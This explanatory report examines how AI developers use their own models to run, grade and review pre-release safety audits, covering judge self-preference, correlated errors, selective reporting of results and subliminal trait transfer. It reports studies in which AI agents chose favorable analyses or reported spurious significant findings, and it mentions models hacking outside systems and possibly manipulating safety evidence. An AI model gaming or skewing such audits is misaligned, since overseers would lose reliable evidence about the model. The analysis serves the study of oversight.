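# When an AI developer's own AI audits that developer's models

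## Who judges a model before release, and what they stand to gain

Large AI models, which power chatbots and software that carries out tasks on its own, go through safety tests before public release. Testers look for abilities that would help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct by the model itself, such as lying to its user. The model's developer, the company that trained it, normally runs most of these tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model.

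People and organizations outside the developer, called external evaluators, also test models or review the developer's evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a nonprofit research group) and Frontier Design all tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic itself made the overall judgment that the risk was low.

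Developers publish their findings in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, appeared on September 1 and is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk ratings and its decision to launch. It also acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that these internal evaluations did not.

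Much of the testing consists of staged conversations and simulated jobs in which AI models play most of the parts. An investigator model talks to the model being tested, called the target model, while posing as a user or a colleague, or gives it a task on a simulated computer. A judge model then scores the transcript of what the target did. A large set of these scenarios is called an automated behavioral audit. All of the models can come from one developer. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the investigators were its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards, and the judge was Mythos 5.

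### The developers' own rules

The developer also defines what counts as too dangerous in a voluntary safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published such a framework.

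Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, describes itself as voluntary. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The industry-wide recommendations ask for a strong argument that a model is safe, not a specific test score, and Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind these assessments, and might be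 able to manipulate the evidence.

The second version of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that if a model poses an unacceptable risk, OpenAI promises to delay it or add safeguards. Approval for a release is based on the company's own reports on capabilities and safeguards, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

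Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, uses levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks unless the developer adds protections. The company involves external parties "where required or appropriate", according to its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

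All three are self-assessment. The developer writes the rule, gathers the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is often not clearly defined. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". There has since been some outside scrutiny. In April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, gained the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The White House Accord of September 2026 adds auditors, whom the developers themselves hire.

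### Six steps to a verdict

Six steps, together called the chain of judgment, lead from a worry about a model to a verdict on it. For example, a developer might want to know whether its new office assistant ever reports a backup that it never made.

1. Choosing tests. The staff put false reports about backups on the list and leave out false reports about payments. A model can propose scenarios by the hundred, though for the Mythos 5.1 audit people at Anthropic wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions by hand.

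2. Building and repairing the test software. A programmer, or a coding agent that runs on the developer's own model, writes a fake file server whose backup tool always fails. In some runs the server crashes too early. Whoever repairs it also settles whether those runs count.

3. Running the tests. An investigator model plays an office manager who asks for a backup and later asks whether it is done. It holds 500 such conversations.

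4. Grading. In 480 transcripts the target admits the failure, and in 5 it plainly lies. In the other 15 it replies that it has "dealt with the backup request", which could mean anything. A strict judge model counts 20 false reports, or 4%. A lenient one counts 5, or 1%.

5. Writing and reviewing the report. The draft gives the figure of 1% and leaves out the doubtful replies. The developer may have another of its models check the draft against internal records. Anthropic had Claude review both the alignment section of the September card, which covers the model's own conduct, and the risk assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August.

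6. Deciding on release. The developer's rule permits false reports in up to 2% of cases. Its executives see 1% and approve. At 4% they would have held the assistant back.

People make the final decision, but they base it on a figure that the developer's own models may have produced from start to finish. In this case, the verdict depended entirely on how a judge model interpreted fifteen vague sentences.

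### Interest, bias and error

Suppose that 4% was the right figure. It does not follow that anyone cheated, or even that anyone wanted the lower number.

The developer has an interest in the result because it earns money if the assistant goes on sale. An organization has an institutional conflict of interest when it gains or loses from a verdict it is responsible for reaching. The developer has this conflict even if every score is correct.

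Bias is a skew in the scores, and it can exist even when the judge has no stake in the result. A judge model has no financial stake, but it may still score its own output higher than the quality warrants (self-preference) or do the same for other models from its developer (family preference). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

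Judges also make honest errors, which need no motive and may not lean consistently in one direction. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests whether hidden instructions in files or emails can hijack Claude. It discovered that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a default setting had changed. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan stood to gain from the mistake. A second judge can catch a mistake like this unless it makes the same one. The tendency of two judges to miss the same things, called correlated error, makes the second judge less useful than it seems.

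Interests, biases and honest errors require different evidence to detect. A company's accounts show an interest before anyone reads a transcript. Finding a bias requires comparing many scores with a trusted standard. People usually find an honest error by repeating or checking the work.

### What the developer gains, and what holds it back

A favorable verdict lets the developer start selling the model, which earns nothing from customers while it is on hold. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model produces, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also now has public shareholders to consider because it recently listed on the stock market, according to Tahiti Infos' November article *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux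 modèles d'IA*.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests how much an unfavorable verdict can disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that after internal tests of its coming model Astra, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month it disclosed that it had paused two weeks of training intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Until the training runs met the new requirements, staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads", Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business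 Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The verdict on Astra was only part of the cause, as another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A reassuring verdict can also help a developer politically, because legislators who trust companies' own tests have less reason to require outside ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the company wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and blamed "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Another is that Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The list comes from one side of a dispute, and it shows what the company argued for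 but not its motives.

Developers also face strong pressure not to clear a dangerous model. One that does risks lawsuits from the people the model harms, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face immediately damages its reputation. Employees who care about safety can object, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that gives its employees more channels for reporting suspected violations of its framework. In the Astra case, OpenAI's own tests produced a result against its financial interest, but OpenAI still made it public, and its *Path to Astra* of September 1 confirmed that the model had met the threshold.

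Anthropic has also delayed its work without an adverse verdict on a model. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining, usually the first stage of building a model, from November to January. He called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it. Dozens of employees moved to safety and security work, and Tahiti Infos reported that more than 100 others would follow. Investors do not seem to have minded, since HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported an 8% rise in the share price along with the news.

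These cases show that developers do not always put commercial interest first. The cases cannot show how often they do, because companies announce their restraint, but nobody announces that a hopeful reader let a doubtful transcript pass. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The voluntary frameworks rely mostly on developers being willing.

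### Why developers use AI for this work

People could not read everything the tests produce. In its behavioral audit, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model, some of which contain dozens of separate conversations, and the judge model scores each session on several dozen qualities. At fifteen minutes a session, one person would need more than 1,000 hours, or half a working year, to read them all. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts by hand.

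The release schedule doesn't allow half a year either. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The pace also affects readers outside the company. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says the reviewer had just gone through similar documents for three other models and skipped parts of the 319-page card. Monitoring a model in use leaves even less time. At OpenAI, simple classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, and the company wants an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

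Skilled testers are also scarce. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an in-house method that would find as much as all of them combined in the area of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, about three months early, the company declared the goal met by an automated system, based on its own comparison.

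A developer has practical reasons to choose an auditor from the same model family. Its latest model may be the strongest it has, and weaker models can miss problems. When Anthropic used older models to check some of its training tasks for loopholes, they missed tricks that more capable models later used. But Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the loopholes when it gives them much more computing time and better instructions. A developer can also show its own model material that it would probably not send to a competitor. Some sessions in Anthropic's audit include copies of the company's internal code and records of real work by its staff.

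## How a company's interest and a model's bias add up

When a developer uses its own model as the judge, the company's interest and the judge's bias can distort the same measured rate. Two small errors in the same direction can push that rate under the release limit even if neither would do so alone.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a new model misbehaves in 3.0% of test scenarios and the developer's rule allows at most 2.5%. An accurate test would stop the release.

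If the judge is lenient and overlooks a tenth of the misbehavior, it reports 2.7%. The model still fails.

In a second case, the judge is accurate, but the staff try five configurations of the test, each with a reasonable prompt for the judge in slightly different words. The results scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 0.3 percentage points, and the staff report the lowest. If the five results are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or about 0.35 points, below the true rate. The staff then report 2.65%, and the model fails again.

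A developer with both the lenient judge and the five tries starts from 2.7%, loses another 0.35 points and reports 2.35%. The model passes.

These figures are averages, and luck can push any single result over or under the limit. The same assumptions give the chance that the model passes:

| Judge and number of tries | Average reported rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, one configuration | 3.0% | 5% |
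| Lenient judge, one configuration | 2.7% | 25% |
| Accurate judge, best of five | 2.65% | 22% |
| Lenient judge, best of five | 2.35% | 77% |

Leniency alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of passing, and selection alone adds 17. Together they add 72.

The result depends on the five configurations being independent. If the prompts tend to err in the same direction, the lowest result is less extreme, and once their correlation exceeds about two thirds, the combined average stays above the limit. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the same effect for public rankings of AI models. In their scenarios, picking the best of 27 related versions of a model required as much correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

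### Choosing among defensible tests

Real prompts can differ by much more than 0.3 points. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use each of them to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. For GPT-4.1 it ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, but that would be enough to decide whether a model near a limit passes. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was right, and a developer could defend any of them.

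Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that the mix of model families on a panel of judges changed 18.5% of head-to-head results compared with a balanced panel.

A developer can also leave the threshold vague until the results are in. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two AI agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fit a hypothesis. One agent's estimates moved only a little, but 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and the agent declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of those 12. Under ordinary instructions, it did so in 2 of 9 plans without a rule. The instruction did not have this effect on the other agent, whose share of significant results in the positive direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%.

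Companies have used this kind of freedom in public rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions of Meta's models that were tested on Chatbot Arena before Meta released Llama 4. The site, where users vote between two anonymous answers, let a few companies test many versions and withhold the scores they did not like. Choosing a model for a popularity ranking is quite different from choosing a judge for a safety test, but picking the best score has the same statistical effect in both cases.

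*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who reword a prompt and rerun it until they get the result they want. Readers of the final report have little chance of noticing this. Anyone who repeats the published configuration may well get the same result, because the researchers chose that configuration for the result it gave.

An AI agent can also select favorable results itself, without anyone asking it to cheat. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data that contained no real effects. A single analysis fixed in advance would give a "statistically significant" result about 5% of the time by chance. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. Some agents tried to correct for the number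 of analyses they had considered, but this did not solve the problem, because the data had already influenced which analyses they considered. Agents did not always select favorable results, though. On real data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis whether or not the numbers looked good.

Selection by an agent is easier to measure than a person's. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and reran it on many subsamples of the data to measure how much more often it chose its analysis when the result looked favorable. Correcting for that brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The method assumes that nobody changes the instructions after seeing the results, so it would not detect a manager asking for another run with a new prompt.

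### A harder look at bad results

Developers have a good reason to recheck an alarming result, since test software often breaks. The trouble starts when nobody rechecks the reassuring ones.

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 500 conversations. Five of the flags are mistaken, but the judge has also missed five real cases, so its figure of 4% happens to be correct. Staff who reread only the flagged conversations remove the five mistaken flags but don't find the five missed cases. They report 3%, which is too low even though each correction was right.

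*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that help a company's staff run product experiments. It quotes a request to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The company now audits completed sessions for exclusions that people add after seeing the results.

A belief alone can make an AI agent scrutinize results unevenly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and a short paragraph stating an opinion. They asked for rigorous analysis but not for any particular result. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. Agents given opposing opinions on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state tended to reach opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human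 researchers with opposing views. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the experimenters scrambled the immigration figures to remove any real effect.

The agents' logs show how this happened. Two agents with opposite opinions saw nearly the same small negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration opinion took it as evidence for its view. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 final reports, and most of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 agreed in 31 cases. Checking finished reports for errors will therefore miss much of this bias. Miao and colleagues studied scientific questions, so it is unclear how strongly believing a model is safe would influence an agent auditing it.

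### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second judge model helps depends on how strongly its errors are correlated with the first one's.

Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss a flaw in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the misses have a correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the joint rate for a miss rate p is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

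With r = 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches 8.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

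Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The researchers separately measured how similar each pair's mistakes were, beyond the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges showed the bias after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

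The models in those two studies are now old. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and 0.60 on a set of 300 pairs about safety, both slightly worse than the 0.5 in the calculation above. By the researchers' measure, the three judges together supplied about as much information as 1.4 independent judges would.

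Using different companies' models did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors, which was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three of Google's own. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more, since the errors of leading models and small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel was less accurate on general questions, where its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

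Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, while the same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

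Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models failed together on about 3% of questions, far more often than their pairwise correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

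The size of the effect varies a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports just 0.12 for Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. None of these experiments asked judges to find misconduct in long transcripts of an agent at work, so 0.5 is only a plausible value for an audit. A developer can find the real value only by measuring it on transcripts in which people have already found the flaws.

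### What judge and target learn from each other

A judge and a target from the same developer may share training data, including text that earlier models wrote, and may learn the same idea of good conduct. If that idea wrongly treats a vague answer as honest enough, the target learns to give vague answers and the judge learns to accept them. In the office assistant's audit, such a judge would accept the fifteen doubtful replies about backups.

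Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested part of this. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained small "student" models on each set of answers, and asked the original three models to compare the students. In four of six comparisons, judges favored the students trained on their own output, with win rates on average 16% to 28% above the mean of the two judges' ratings. In the other two, both involving GPT-4o and Llama, the effect was close to zero.

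Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
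3. They train a student model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal. It often names cats.

Cloud's team attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same internal settings. In that case, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. The team found no transfer between models that started with different settings.

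Later work shows that a common base is not strictly necessary, though it made a very large difference in the setting tested. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two shared neither their starting settings nor the order of their training data, 19% of the students did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

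Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is fragile and results from LoRA, an inexpensive training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually faded when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training a whole model, but that model was far smaller than any that developers now sell.

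*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behavior can also pass between models, even when the teacher only scores text that the student has written. Reading the training data may not reveal the problem, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes such data as showing little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or an AI judge. If a bad trait reached both a judge and its target in this way, the judge might not recognize it as a fault, though these experiments did not test whether that happens.

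### What a clean report is worth

Leniency also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have a serious flaw, and an audit passes 90% of the 900 sound models, or 810. If it also passes 30% of the flawed models, 30 of the 840 that pass are flawed, or 3.6%. If a more lenient audit passes 60% of the flawed models, 60 of the 870 that pass are flawed, or 6.9%. The risk has nearly doubled, but the report looks the same in both cases. To tell the two audits apart, a reader would need to know how often each one catches flaws that someone has planted or already confirmed.

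Readers may be less inclined to question a verdict if it comes from a machine with no salary or shares. The evidence for this is mixed. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people consider an unfavorable decision fairer, and react less negatively to it, if it comes from an AI rather than a person. But *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, found no overall difference in how biased people thought an algorithm and a human officer were. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* notes that people may be reluctant to rely on algorithms even when they see them as more consistent and objective. These findings concern members of the public, and executives or regulators reading a safety report may react differently.

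In the police experiment, people considered a decision much less biased when it turned out well. Executives who get the answer they hoped for may likewise question it less, whether a person or a model did the grading.

### When the errors cancel

Two distortions can also offset each other. In the invented example, a judge that overcounted misbehavior by 12% would almost exactly cancel the effect of choosing the best of five configurations, and the developer would report the true rate of 3.0%.

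Some designers make their judges harsh on purpose. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, labels 16.4% of harmful answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers harmful. Its designers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. But a judge that harsh would be useless for checking a limit of 2.5%, because false alarms would far outnumber the real cases.

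A company that chooses its own judge may also lose the protection that a harsh judge offers against the company's interest in good results. Harsh judges make the company's models look worse, so staff comparing judge configurations are most likely to reject them. Harsh judges also raise many false alarms, which gives staff a reason to reread only the flagged transcripts. Harshness protects best if someone sets the choice of judge and the rules for rereading before any results come in.

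A consistent bias does less damage when judging which of two models is worse. If a judge overlooks a tenth of all misbehavior, rates of 3.0% and 4.0% become 2.7% and 3.6%, which leaves the order unchanged. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* relies on this by grading each system against a fixed reference under the same judge, though it warns against treating its rates as precise. In Zhang's experiment, the six models mostly ranked in a similar order across the twelve prompts, with an average agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical. The highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their places, but the order of closely ranked models such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often depended on the prompt.

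Comparing two models only works if the judge treats both alike, and Kim and colleagues found evidence that it may not. When they used one model's answers as the standard for marking others, it overrated weaker models, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated stronger models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong. An older model judging its more capable successor might therefore be too harsh, against the company's interest. The experiment used exam questions, and it is unclear whether the same holds for judgments about conduct.

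Release rules often require more than a ranking of models. A developer can test whether its new model behaves worse than the previous one under the same judge, but a favorable result is reassuring only if the previous model was safe enough.

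## Experiments on whether AI judges favor their own family

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether AI judges are fair when an answer they are judging is their own or comes from a related model. Many judges favor such answers, but the effect varies widely, and some judge their own answers more harshly than those of any other model. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is favoritism.

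### Why win rates mislead

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarize news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of which it had written, and asked which was better.

Even without human ratings for comparison, the judges' choices showed signs of self-preference. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standard to the same two summaries, the probabilities each gave to its own summary would add up to 1. For each pair of judges, the sum was greater than 1, so at least one of the two favored its own summaries.

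GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people or other models 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, the models that recognized their own summaries best also favored them most. The researchers suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it, but a correlation alone does not prove that.

The order of the two summaries also affected the models' choices. When the experimenters swapped the summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Later experimenters therefore usually show each pair in both orders or shuffle the answers.

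The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer. But a judge that does so nine times out of ten may just write better answers. One way around this is to ask other judges about the same answer, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did with medical questions. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors in the United States had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

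self-preference = average place from the seven outside judges − place from the answer's own judge.

First place counts as 1, so a positive result means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. All the judges rank the same text, which means that its quality cancels out. The places in this table follow from the win rates and differences that Ansari and colleagues report:

| Model | Rivals it ranked below itself | Average place from its own judge | Average place from outside judges | Self-preference |
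|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate when models judge their own answers, but this overstates its bias because the other judges also rank its answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower win rate and three times Claude's bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranks most of its rivals above itself, yet it still ranks its own answers slightly higher than the other judges do.

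On average, judges moved their own answers up by 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The figure was about the same, 1.26, when the judges ranked a sample of answers without a list of criteria. It was roughly half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62, when they ranked conversations between a model and a simulated patient.

This measure also has weaknesses. An answer that outside judges put in second place can rise by only one place, so Opus showed nearly the largest bias possible, and we can't tell from the table whether Opus is a fairer judge than Sol. Every judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other answers down. If all eight did this equally, about an eighth of the 1.22 places would come from this side effect. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so nobody knows yet which rankings were right.

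A judge can also rank its own answers favorably while scoring them too low. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than outside judges gave them, but still ranked them above most rivals, apparently because it was a strict marker that was less strict with itself. Four of the eight judges clearly scored their own answers too generously, two scored them too harshly, and two were close to the outside average. A safety test with a fixed limit depends on scores, so a bias in rankings does not necessarily push a model under the limit.

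### Equal answers and checkable answers

Researchers can also control for quality by comparing only equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

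Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and one of equal quality, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer both times. Some of those choices could reflect chance or a general preference for a certain style, so the researchers also measured how often the model picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. They defined the bias as the difference between the two rates.

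LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model by the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and another model's in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and another model's in 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favored themselves, nine disfavored themselves and three were near zero. A result near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. One of the three, Llama 3.2 3B, picked its own answer both times in only 0.7% of pairs because its choice depended almost entirely on the order of the answers.

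This method's weak point is that two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, decide what counts as equal. Their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.66. Three human experts sorted a set of deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude judge will seem to underrate its own. This might help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored itself here while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 favored itself in the medical study, although the models and tasks also differed.

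Yang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models where it was large. The judge had to decide separately which answer was more relevant, accurate, deep, logical and clear, and the answer favored in a majority of the five decisions won.

A third approach uses tasks whose answers a computer program can check. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) applied it to mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) extended it to grading by checklist, which is closer to how a judge model scores a transcript in an audit. Twelve judge models decided whether answers met individual requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. The researchers looked only at requirements that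 the answer had failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If a judge passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of the others', the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

On the software tests, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, including Llama 4 Maverick (1.34), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.78) and GPT-5 (20). GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks. Because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. It was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But testing GPT-5 only on other models' code would not have revealed its leniency towards its own. The effect was weaker on simple writing instructions, where eleven judges had a ratio above 1 but only two of those results were statistically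 significant.

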